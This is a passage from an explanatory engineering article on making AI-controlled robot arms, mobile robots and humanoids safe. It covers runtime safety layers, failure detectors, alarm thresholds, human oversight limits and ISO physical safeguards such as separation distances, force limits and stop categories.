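The formula doesn't include the AI's error rate. A worse network triggers the fallback controller more often and gets less work done, but the bound stays the same. An engineer can therefore replace the network without a new safety argument, as long as the safety layer, its state estimate and the fallback controller don't change.

### Situations that the sensors cannot tell apart

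A safety layer can't respond correctly to a difference that its sensors don't detect. Suppose a work glove lies in a robot arm's path. The arm can safely push the glove aside if it's empty, but must not touch it if a worker's hand is inside. From above, an empty glove and a worn one may look almost the same.

Wan and colleagues proved a limit for such cases:

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In this example, α is the chance that the layer allows the push when the glove contains a hand, and β is the chance that it blocks the push when the glove is empty. δ measures how much the sensor readings differ between the two situations, from 0 when they are statistically identical to 1 when they never overlap.

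If δ is 0.1, a safety layer that allows the push in only 1 percent of cases when a hand is present has to block it in at least 89 percent of cases when no hand is present. No software can do better with the same readings. More images help only if they contain some information about whether a hand is present.

There are still ways to run the machine safely. A fixed guard can keep hands out of the area, so that every glove there is empty. The safety layer can restrict the arm to motions that are safe whether or not there is a hand in the glove, such as going around it. If no such motion exists, the fallback controller can stop the arm. A different sensor, such as one that detects body heat, would also help by raising δ.

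### If the model of the machine is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on a model of how the machine responds. Suppose the bench arm approaches the fixture at 1.7 m/s, the limit the filter correctly calculated for an arm that brakes at 5 m/s², but a heavy part reduces its braking to 3 m/s². If the measured distance is 0.5 m, the true distance could be as little as 0.45 m, in which case the tool would hit the fixture at about 1.1 m/s.

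Jäger and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong model on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering commands, and a Simplex monitor had to switch to a verified fallback controller in time. The monitor predicted the robot's position one control step (0.05 s) ahead. In 4,000 runs of a simulation that used the same model as the monitor, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The real robot went far beyond the limit with the same one-step prediction, so the researchers made the monitor predict further ahead.

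| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation of the real robot, across nine setups |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4–11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.3–2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.6–1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.4–0.7 m |

The model left out wheel slip, acceleration limits and motor delays. Making the monitor look further ahead compensated for these omissions because it then switched earlier. With a lookahead of 0.6 s, the monitor kept a robot controlled by a neural network within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban track.

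So a margin can make up for a wrong model, but the researchers chose its size by experiment, and the original proof does not cover it. A stronger remedy is to put the worst measured behaviour into the model, such as how the arm brakes when it is carrying its heaviest part and its brakes are worn. But more detailed models take longer to verify. Checking one fallback controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, even though the model described the robot's error with only two variables.

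### If the layer shares a camera with the AI

As with redundant sensors, a safety layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the AI. Suppose the AI proposes a dangerous motion once in 100 decisions, and the layer misses one dangerous motion in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous motion gets through once in 100,000 decisions. If glare also makes both fail together once in 10,000 decisions, dangerous motions get through about 11 times as often. Halving the layer's error rate would then reduce that total by only about 5%.

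In current research systems, the safety layer often shares sensors with the AI component. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests on a real arm, one external camera supplied images to both the AI policy and the filter. Nesti and colleagues based their rover's monitor on laser distance measurements because they considered camera images less trustworthy. But the rover's network used the same laser measurements to steer, so a glass door that the laser missed could have misled both the network and the monitor.

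Recognition software can be another shared weakness. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations, a vision-language model named the object to avoid. In 6 of 624 runs, it gave a plausible but incorrect name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. The overall collision rate didn't reveal this error. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for systems with large AI models. They warn that perception errors carry over into the scene description that the checks rely on. They recommend that perception software report "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was built for, so that the layer can respond cautiously.

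Engineers usually address this by giving the safety layer its own simple sensor, such as a laser scanner that detects only whether something is nearby. Such a sensor can't distinguish a hand from a housing, so the layer has to treat both as a hand. Learned detectors that look for signs of failure in the AI can add information, but they may share its blind spots. The layer and the AI can also share a calibration file, a power supply or an engineer's wrong assumption about the heaviest part. Engineers therefore have to look for common causes of failure throughout the machine, not only in the sensors.

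### Excessive caution

A safety layer that blocks every action would be safe, but the robot could do no work. Because position measurements can be off by up to 0.2 m, the braking filter keeps the bench arm from approaching anything measured to be within 0.2 m, so the arm can never insert a part. The layer needs a separate rule that permits slow, gentle contact at the housing, backed by certified limits on speed and force.

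Filters can also make an AI policy worse at its task. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the filter pushed the arm away from the paths in its training demonstrations, and the policy often didn't recover. This is the compounding-error problem again, with the filter causing the first deviation. The table shows how often the arm completed the task, with results for two ways of collecting more varied demonstrations in the last column.

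| Task and model | No filter (every run hit the obstacle) | Filter | Filter and more varied demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65–75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75–90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70–90% |

The varied demonstrations followed curved and offset paths, so the policy had learned to complete the task from places where the filter might push it. All the models trained on the same number of demonstrations, so the difference came from the demonstrations' variety rather than their number. The filter was still necessary, because without it the π0.5 policies with varied training hit familiar obstacles in 20 to 35 percent of sponge runs and unfamiliar ones in 50 to 65 percent.

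An overly cautious safety layer can also be dangerous, because people tend to weaken or switch off a safeguard that raises too many false alarms, as Uber did with its test car. Better sensors help reduce false alarms because they narrow the range of possible states, so the layer can certify more actions.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

The bench arm's fallback is usually to stop, although stopping while the tool presses on a finger would keep the finger trapped. For some other machines, stopping is itself unsafe. A walking robot that cuts its motors falls over, and a reactor keeps producing heat after its controller stops.

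Simplex needs a fallback controller that can keep the machine safe, but the machine doesn't have to stop. Nesti and colleagues' fallback controller kept the pendulum balanced, and the reactor's fallback controller would apply full cooling. The recoverable region limits how much freedom the AI can have. If that region is small, the AI has to stay close to conditions the fallback controller can handle and loses some of its advantage.

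Using several fallback controllers can enlarge the region. Jäger and colleagues combined a slow controller that could recover from more states with a faster one. In simulation, the combination let the main controller stray slightly further from the path before a switch was necessary. But on the real robot, with the monitor's look-ahead set to 0.5 s, only the combination broke the 1 m limit, in 3 of 43 interventions. The violations occurred when the faster controller took over directly. Each additional fallback controller adds transitions that engineers have to verify.

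If a machine has no fallback that works from the states it will reach, a safety layer cannot supply one. The designer has to change the machine, for example by adding a tank of chemical that stops the reaction, or restrict the AI to giving advice.

### Harms that the layer does not measure

A safety layer can work as designed and still allow an accident if none of its variables describe the hazard. Suppose a laboratory robot pours the right amount of liquid at the right speed but from the wrong bottle, and the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The robot hits nothing, spills nothing and stays within every limit on speed and force. A barrier function based on distance stays positive throughout, so the layer does not intervene, because none of its variables describe the chemical.

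*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) demonstrates a similar gap. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel budget. A Simplex layer that checked only for driving hazards such as collisions detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44 percent of its missions, the same as with no layer.

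The researchers then added checkpoints, restricted areas and the remaining budget to the variables that the monitor predicted. The monitor detected problems in 59 percent of runs, and the success rate rose to 73 percent. Entries into restricted areas fell from 31 to 15 percent. The monitor could detect these faults only because the researchers had thought to include the relevant variables.

Some harms are hard to express as variables. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trains a barrier function on camera images to stop a real robot arm from spilling a bag. Without a filter, the arm spilled it every time. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters whose rules are given in words, such as which objects to avoid or the order in which to stack coloured blocks, and tests them in simulation.

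Learned filters can cover harms that nobody can write as a formula, but they bring back the errors that the separate layer was meant to avoid. A filter that looks for the wrong bottle in an image can make the same mistake as the AI that picked the bottle up. A barcode reader that checks the bottle against the recipe is much easier to verify, although it still depends on the bottle being labeled correctly.

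## Can the system or a person notice a bad decision in time?

A safety layer can't block a bad decision that breaks none of its limits, such as gently pushing a part into the wrong hole. Catching such a mistake requires either software that estimates how likely the AI is to be wrong or a person who is watching. A warning helps only if it comes while the machine can still avoid the harm and people haven't learned to ignore such warnings.

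### Estimating a policy's uncertainty

Failure detectors usually reduce the evidence about each decision to one score that should be high when the policy is likely to fail. The simplest score uses the probabilities that some policies assign to their own outputs.

Another method measures disagreement among proposed actions. Many policies generate actions with some randomness, so software can request ten actions for the same image and measure how much they differ. An ensemble compares actions from several separately trained networks instead.

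A third kind of score measures how far the current image is from past data by comparing the network's internal numbers for that image with those from earlier runs. Researchers can also train a small second network to predict failure from these numbers.

*SAFE* (2025) compared all of these except ensembles. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so 50 is no better than a coin toss. "New tasks" are tasks the detector was not trained on.

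| Score | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable part of the output | 56 | 62 | 54 | 49 |
| Disagreement among ten actions | 71 | 71 | not tested | not tested |
| Distance from earlier runs | 81 | 74 | 80 | 60 |
| Small network reading internal numbers | 81 | 78 | 87 | 64 |

The output probabilities were nearly useless, and no method did well on new tasks with a real arm. The researchers did not test disagreement on the real arm because generating the extra actions it needs takes too long.

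All these scores can miss a confident error. If glare misleads the network, all ten sampled actions may lead to the same wrong place. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that compares successive action chunks. It catches erratic behaviour but misses a robot that steadily drifts off course or stalls, so the researchers added a vision-language model to detect lack of progress.

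Measuring how far a scene is from past data helps catch bad decisions only when the scene looks unusual. If someone bumps the bench arm's camera by half a degree, the image hardly changes, but the calculated target position shifts by 8.7 mm. The measure can also raise false alarms, such as when a housing comes in a new colour but the arm handles it perfectly.

### From a score to a threshold

Engineers still have to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from recorded examples, without assuming that the score is reliable.

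Suppose an engineer records the highest score during each of 99 successful insertions and wants false alarms in at most 5 percent of successful insertions. With n recorded scores and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

Here k is 95. If the next successful insertion comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

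This guarantee has three important limits:

- It covers false alarms, not missed failures. A detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy it and catch only about 5 percent of failures.
- It is an average. If a tenth of the housings are shiny, the false-alarm rate could be 41 percent on those and 1 percent on the rest.
- It applies to one detector. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, combined two detectors and sounded an alarm if either one did. If each has a 5 percent limit, the combined limit is 10 percent.

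The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones, and a robot's own actions can break that condition. A policy that turns left leads to different images from one that turns right. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated for one policy isn't directly valid for the next, so updating the network can invalidate the threshold. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes the same problem when a controller reaches states unlike those in its offline data, and widens the error bounds to compensate.

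If no event's probability changes by more than 8 percentage points in a new situation, a 95 percent guarantee falls to 87 percent at worst. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds that only changes in the distribution of the policy's errors matter, so starting the robot farther from an obstacle may leave the guarantee intact. But engineers rarely know how large the change is.

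Failure detectors can raise far more false alarms than intended when tasks or conditions change. *SAFE*'s detectors exceeded their false-alarm targets on new tasks in three of five test setups. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, calibrated detectors on normal towel-handling runs, then tested them with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Some detectors flagged most of the successful runs as failures.

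### A planner that asks for help

KnowNo, an early system that used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person, works with a language-model planner. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The system works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
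2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. It sets the threshold using about 400 example scenes with known right answers.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

This guarantee limits mistakes, unlike the false-alarm guarantee above. With a target of 85 percent, the options kept include the right one in at least 85 percent of scenes, provided new scenes resemble the examples. If the person always answers correctly, the planner chooses correctly at least that often.

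For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues give each example plan the score of its least certain correct step. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, even though each action affects what the robot sees next.

A physical robot arm sorting toy food succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials, against a target of 75 percent. Without help, it succeeded in 38 percent. But it asked for help in 92 percent of trials, partly because the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous.

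The guarantee still holds with a weaker model, but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen test, the robot needed help in 67 percent of cases with the main model and 86 percent with GPT-3.5, and the rate of correct plans was almost the same. Those models are now far out of date, but the method works with newer ones.

The guarantee covers only the plan. In the kitchen, 87 percent of plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76 percent of tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the planner describes the scene correctly, so nothing prompts the robot to ask about the metal bowl if it has not detected it.

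### Detecting failures while the arm moves

A person can't review every decision of a policy that makes five a second. Since 2025, researchers have built automatic failure detectors for such policies, using different kinds of training data.

Xu and colleagues trained their failure detector only on successful runs, because nobody can list every way a task might fail. It learns what normal observations look like and flags departures. Averaged over the tasks, the best detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged) of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. *SAFE*'s detector learns from both successful and failed runs and adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

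Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, also used only successful runs, but they used them to estimate how far through the task the robot is. Their detector raises an alarm when that estimate falls too far behind schedule. They compared it with other detectors in simulation, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Robometer, in the table, is a large vision-language model that estimates progress from video.

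| Detector | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 60% of the way through |
| SAFE, simpler version | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| Robometer, with extra training | 34% | 72% | 56% |

The best detector missed almost a quarter of the failures. Some were particularly hard to see, such as when a real arm pouring coffee beans spilled a few although its motion looked normal. The progress probe did worse than chance at recognizing this failure, but that result comes from only 20 runs, and a version trained on other tasks did much better.

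An alarm halfway through a run may be early or late, depending on when the failure began, so Liu and colleagues used a language model to mark roughly when each simulated failure started. Their system, ReAP, combines a detector, which analyzes the current image, and a predictor, which estimates where the proposed actions will lead. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the accuracy figures they report.

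| Policy and detector | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average alarm time, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, ReAP | 78% | 5% | 5% before the failure began |
| π0, SAFE | 84% | 11% | 2% after |
| π0, Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12% before |
| OpenVLA, ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8% before |
| OpenVLA, SAFE | 49% | 12% | 5% after |
| OpenVLA, FIPER | 68% | 7% | 49% after |

Diff-DAgger, which measures uncertainty in how a policy generates its actions, gave the earliest warnings but raised an alarm in almost every run. ReAP's average lead with OpenVLA was about 43 steps in a 535-step run, or about two seconds at 20 steps a second. Software can stop an arm in that time, but some alarms came later than the average, which also excludes the failures that ReAP missed.

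Some warnings can come much earlier. In one simulated setup, *SAFE*'s detector had flagged 40 percent of the failures by the end of the first step, presumably because it had learned which starting situations the policy handled badly. An arm that gets such a warning doesn't have to begin the movement.

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) describes a system that predicts the result of a real robot's planned actions shortly before its gripper closes, and cancels the grasp if it looks likely to fail. In 50 live runs for each of four objects, the system caught 76 to 100 percent of the bad grasps. It also cancelled 8 percent of the good grasps on a cup, 11 percent on a pencil and 25 percent on a box.

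Most of these detectors learn to predict task success rather than safety. If the arm swings past a worker's face in a training recording and then inserts the part, the detector learns to classify that motion as normal.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95 percent of bad actions but also flags 5 percent of good ones. This detector would be better than any in Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison. In a day of 10,000 actions, it would catch an average of 9.5 of the 10 bad ones and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

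| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

Catching every bad action instead of 95 percent would barely change these figures. The false-alarm rate affects them far more because good actions are much more common than bad ones.

Published tests often contain about as many failures as successes, which can hide this problem. In the cup test, 92 percent of ContactGuard's cancellations were correct. If only 1 grasp in 100 were bad, about 10 percent of the same detector's cancellations would be correct.

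How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. If the arm pauses for a second and takes another image each time, 500 false alarms a day add up to about eight minutes of delay. If each one calls a person instead, that many false alarms make the detector almost useless. An automatic response can therefore use a sensitive threshold, while an alarm meant for a person needs a much stricter one.

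### A person is too slow for the arm

A person watching for one expected signal, with a finger on the stop button, takes about a quarter of a second to react. At 1 m/s, the bench arm's tool travels 250 mm in that time and another 100 mm while braking. Reacting to an unexpected event more realistically takes a second, so the tool travels 1.1 m in total, which is further than many movements on a bench.

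Slowing the arm down helps much less in contact than in free air. If the arm pushes a part against the bottom of a hole at only 1 mm/s, the position error grows by 1 mm during a one-second reaction time. At the bench arm's stiffness, this adds 100 N of force.

These times assume the person is paying attention. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when asked to do so in a non-emergency. A worker loading housings is busy with that task and is unlikely to do better.

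A person can still help the arm with slower decisions. If the planner can't determine which of two housings the worker wants, it can prompt the worker before the arm moves. Waiting five seconds for an answer only delays the task.

### Attention, skill and too many alarms

It is hard for people to keep watching a machine that almost never fails. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied this to control rooms, pointing out that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was looking at her phone when she was supposed to be monitoring the automated driving.

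Bainbridge also argued that automation weakens the operator skills it relies on in an emergency. An operator who seldom controls the process by hand gets little practice, but has to take over when conditions are unusual and the task is hardest. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the usual displays and recognizing instrument failures. Similarly, a reactor operator may still know how to open the cooling valve but be slow to recognize that it needs opening.

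Alarms can direct attention to a problem, but only when there are few of them. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms. The display showed a valve as open when it was shut, and having so many alarms made it harder to find the cause.

EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, publishes a widely used guide that treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for an operator. The 500 false alarms in the example above come to about one a minute over an eight-hour shift. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98 percent of the time, and so would learn to ignore the detector.

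### Human approval in a slow process

An operator has much more time to react with a reactor. If the optimiser wrongly raises the setpoint from 80 to 100 °C, the operator has about 15 minutes before full cooling might come too late, which is enough time to check another instrument or call a colleague.

Still, nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check while the temperature follows its setpoint. The system can solve this by requesting approval before the change takes effect. The operator then gets the request when the decision is made, and the reactor normally stays at its old setpoint while they consider it.

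However, approval can become a habit. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a reliable but imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. People with the aid missed events that it didn't report, and sometimes followed its advice when it contradicted other instruments that they knew to be accurate. People without the aid monitored better.

The number of requests matters too. An optimiser that proposes a setpoint every five minutes makes 96 requests per eight-hour shift. If 1 in 1,000 is bad, an operator sees a bad one about every ten shifts and approves hundreds of good ones in between. It makes more sense to apply small changes within a proven range automatically and ask the operator only about large or irreversible ones, such as adding the catalyst.

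The operator also needs information that the AI's error has not affected, such as the reading of a second thermometer in a different place or the position of the cooling valve.

Finally, designers have to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. Keeping the old setpoint is usually the right default, but not if the reactor is already overheating and the proposal is to cool it. In that case waiting for approval is dangerous, so the fallback controller should act without it.

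## What limits belong in the machine itself?

A motor too weak to crush a finger protects the worker even if no safety layer, failure detector or operator detects the danger in time. Machine designers therefore prefer such physical limits to any kind of supervision.

### The order of preference

ISO 12100, the general international standard for designing safe machines, sets out three steps. The designer first removes or reduces the hazard, then guards against what remains, then warns people about the rest. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of the robot safety standard that covers the robot itself, contains requirements for each step.

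| Step | Example for the bench arm | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or reduce the hazard | A lighter arm, a rounded gripper, or a slide that lets the worker load housings from outside the arm's reach | The design staying as it is |
| Guard | A fence, or a scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches | The guard being in place and working |
| Warn | A flashing light, floor markings, training | A person noticing and reacting |

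An instruction in a planner's prompt, such as "keep away from the worker's hands", is no stronger than a warning, because the model still has to detect the hands and follow the instruction.

A limit holds regardless of what the AI decides if the limit acts closer to the motor than the AI does and the AI can't change it. A metal stop on a joint keeps the tool out of an area even if the network commands an angle past the stop. A gear ratio can cap the speed, and a slip clutch can cap the force. A lighter arm carries less energy at the same speed.

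Other limits are settings in safety-rated software, which cuts the power if the measured speed exceeds the set maximum. These are easier to adjust, so someone can also adjust them wrongly. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of the robot standard, ISO 10218. The new edition requires checksums and protection against unauthorized changes for these settings. It also caps the "reduced speed" setting at 250 mm/s. At that speed, the bench arm's 20 kg carries 0.6 J of kinetic energy instead of 10 J.

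### Keeping the arm away from people

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops a robot before a person can reach it. In the laser-scanner cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot slows steadily as a person crosses an outer warning field and stops when the person enters the inner protective field.

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person arrives. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

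S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard moved the separation-distance formulas into Annex L, which is binding.

Suppose the bench arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and takes 0.3 s to stop when carrying its heaviest part. If nothing measures the person's speed, the designer assumes the person walks at 1.6 m/s. The last three values in the table are illustrative.

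| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h × (T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 0.64 m |
| v_r × T_r | How far the arm moves before it starts braking | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Braking distance | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach past the sensor before it is detected | 0.13 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the arm's position | 0.001 m |
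| **S** | **Protective distance** | **1.07 m** |

The person's movement accounts for 60 percent of the distance, so a fast reaction matters more than an accurate arm. If the stop command had to come from the arm's neural network, which takes 0.4 s to react, the distance would be 1.85 m. Halving the arm's speed instead would shorten the original distance to about 0.67 m, if the arm also stopped in half the time.

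Separation distances vary widely between real installations. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated 1.17 m for one robot cell. The example in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* comes to only 0.24 m because its robot stops in 0.1 s, and that figure leaves out C and Z_d.

### What poorer sensing costs

The intrusion distance C depends on the smallest object that the sensor reliably detects. *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), gives an example for sensors that monitor a volume around a robot. The example uses a related standard for positioning safeguards, with a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a total response time of 0.3 s. The last column assumes a circular zone around an arm that reaches 0.5 m.

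| Smallest object reliably detected | Undetected reach | Required distance | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 0.39 m (forearm and hand) | 0.97 m | 6.8 m² |
| 70 mm | 0.85 m (whole arm) | 1.45 m | 11.9 m² |
| 200 mm | 0.85 m (whole arm) | 1.58 m | 13.6 m² |

A sensor that detects 55 mm objects typically detects a person's arm from the elbow upwards, so only the forearm can reach in unnoticed. If the smallest object it can detect is 70 mm, it may miss the whole arm, and the floor area needed rises by three quarters. Raising that limit further to 200 mm adds comparatively little area.

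Learned vision can distinguish a person from a trolley, which a laser scanner can't. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025), Bricher and Müller used it to control the speed of an arm that tightened screws on an engine block. The best method shortened the work cycle by more than 15 percent compared with a laser scanner. The method that labels individual body parts measured depth to within about 15 cm at distances up to 4 m from the camera, but at 6 m its error for some body parts exceeded half a metre.

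An engineer can add those errors to Z_d and enlarge the zone. But in some poses a recognition method failed to detect the person at all, and the formula has no term for that. Bricher and Müller tested one person on one task and describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

### Making contact tolerable

Separation monitoring alone doesn't suit the bench arm, because the arm would have to stop whenever the worker loaded a housing. The alternative is power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it below the level that hurts. A designer can also combine the two by slowing the robot to a speed at which contact is safe when someone comes close, as Bricher and Müller did.

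The limits come largely from pain research. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Those results set the limits for quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part. The limits are at least twice as high for transient contact, a blow that lasts less than half a second and from which the body part can recoil.

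To convert a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a mass on a spring. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed the energy of the collision:

½ × m × v² = F² / (2k), so v = F / √(m × k).

F is the force limit, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass m is M × H / (M + H), where M is the robot's moving mass and H is the body part's mass.

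ISO/TS 15066 lists a mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N per mm and a clamping limit of 140 N for the hand. For the chest, it lists 40 kg, 25 N per mm and the same clamping limit. With the bench arm's mass of 20 kg, these values give the following speed limits.

| Contact | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand that can recoil | 280 N | 1.3 m/s |
| Chest of a person who can recoil | 280 N | 0.49 m/s |
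| Hand trapped against the housing | 140 N | 0.11 m/s |

A trapped hand can't recoil, so it absorbs all of the arm's energy. The arm's full speed of 1 m/s is acceptable for a free hand but almost nine times too fast for a trapped one. The simplest improvement may therefore be to leave enough space around the housing that a hand can't get trapped.

These speeds assume that the motors stop pushing on contact. If they keep pushing, the hand and the stiff arm both deflect, and each millimetre of position error adds about 43 N, so an error of 3.3 mm would reach the clamping limit. Impedance control would reduce the force, but only while its software works correctly, so the arm also needs a safety-rated limit on force or motor torque. In Bricher and Müller's force measurements, the safety controller stopped the robot when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton metres, equivalent to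 40 N applied half a metre from that joint.

### Why a sharp tool defeats force limits

Whether a force injures someone also depends on the area it acts on. Suppose the pressure limit for the back of the hand is 200 N per cm². A rounded gripper that touches 1 cm² reaches the 140 N force limit before the pressure limit. A screwdriver tip that touches 0.02 cm² reaches the pressure limit at 4 N.

Such a low limit rules out much useful work. In Xing and colleagues' tests with electrical connectors, the peak force averaged 4.7 N even with the best combination of sensors. The designer has to cover the sharp edge, keep hands away from it or use separation monitoring instead.

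The same robot arm can be safe with one tool and dangerous with another. For this reason, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 that covers complete installations, avoids the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, including its tools and workpieces, can qualify as collaborative.

A general-purpose policy makes this harder because it selects what the robot holds. If the bench arm picks up the worker's screwdriver by mistake, its speed and force may stay within limits that the designer calculated for a blunt plastic part. One solution is a gripper shaped so that it can hold only the part, although this gives up some of the policy's versatility.

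### Stopping, and the hardware that does it

Standards for electrical equipment on machines define three kinds of stop.

| Stop category | What happens | Bench arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The joint brakes close while the arm is still moving |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | The motors slow the arm, then the brakes hold it |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | The motors hold the arm still |

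A Category 0 stop is the easiest to make reliable, because it needs no working software in the robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop. Two switches in series cut the power, so either one can stop the machine if the other sticks, and the system checks both for faults. The calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one every 15,500 years of continuous operation.

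That rate covers only hardware faults, not a designer's mistakes, such as aiming a scanner at the wrong side of the bench.

The robot standard assigns each safety function a performance level from a to e, where e is the most reliable. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists d as the default for the reduced-speed limit and for protective stops, which are triggered by a sensor. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The default for the emergency stop is c. Designers treat the emergency stop as a supplement to the automatic protection because it depends on a person pressing the button.

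Cutting the power can cause harm if it lets the arm or its load fall. An arm that holds a heavy casting overhead needs brakes that close by spring force when the power fails, and a gripper that stays shut without electricity or air pressure. The 2025 standard includes a "normal stop" for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift, which must not unintentionally release the load. It also covers moving the robot without drive power, which matters if the brakes have locked while the tool is pressing on someone's hand.

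### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

A humanoid balances by making constant corrections, so it falls when it loses power. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 J, nearly 50 times the energy of the bench arm at full speed.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to build a certifiable stop for a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a partly enclosed cell. A light curtain monitored the open side, and a safety-rated computer sent the stop command over a wireless link. They could use established methods to assess every step except the last, in which the robot's own balancing policy brings it to a standstill. They couldn't assess that step because nobody has determined how often the policy fails dangerously.

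The safe state of a walking robot is standing still, but it needs working sensors, computers and motors to stay upright. Stopping too abruptly can knock it over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1 s, and the researchers estimated a worst-case total stopping time of about 1.1 s. A person walks almost 1.8 m in that time, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

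The researchers also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and in all 12 trials it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 s. This result is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out even a failure rate of one in five.

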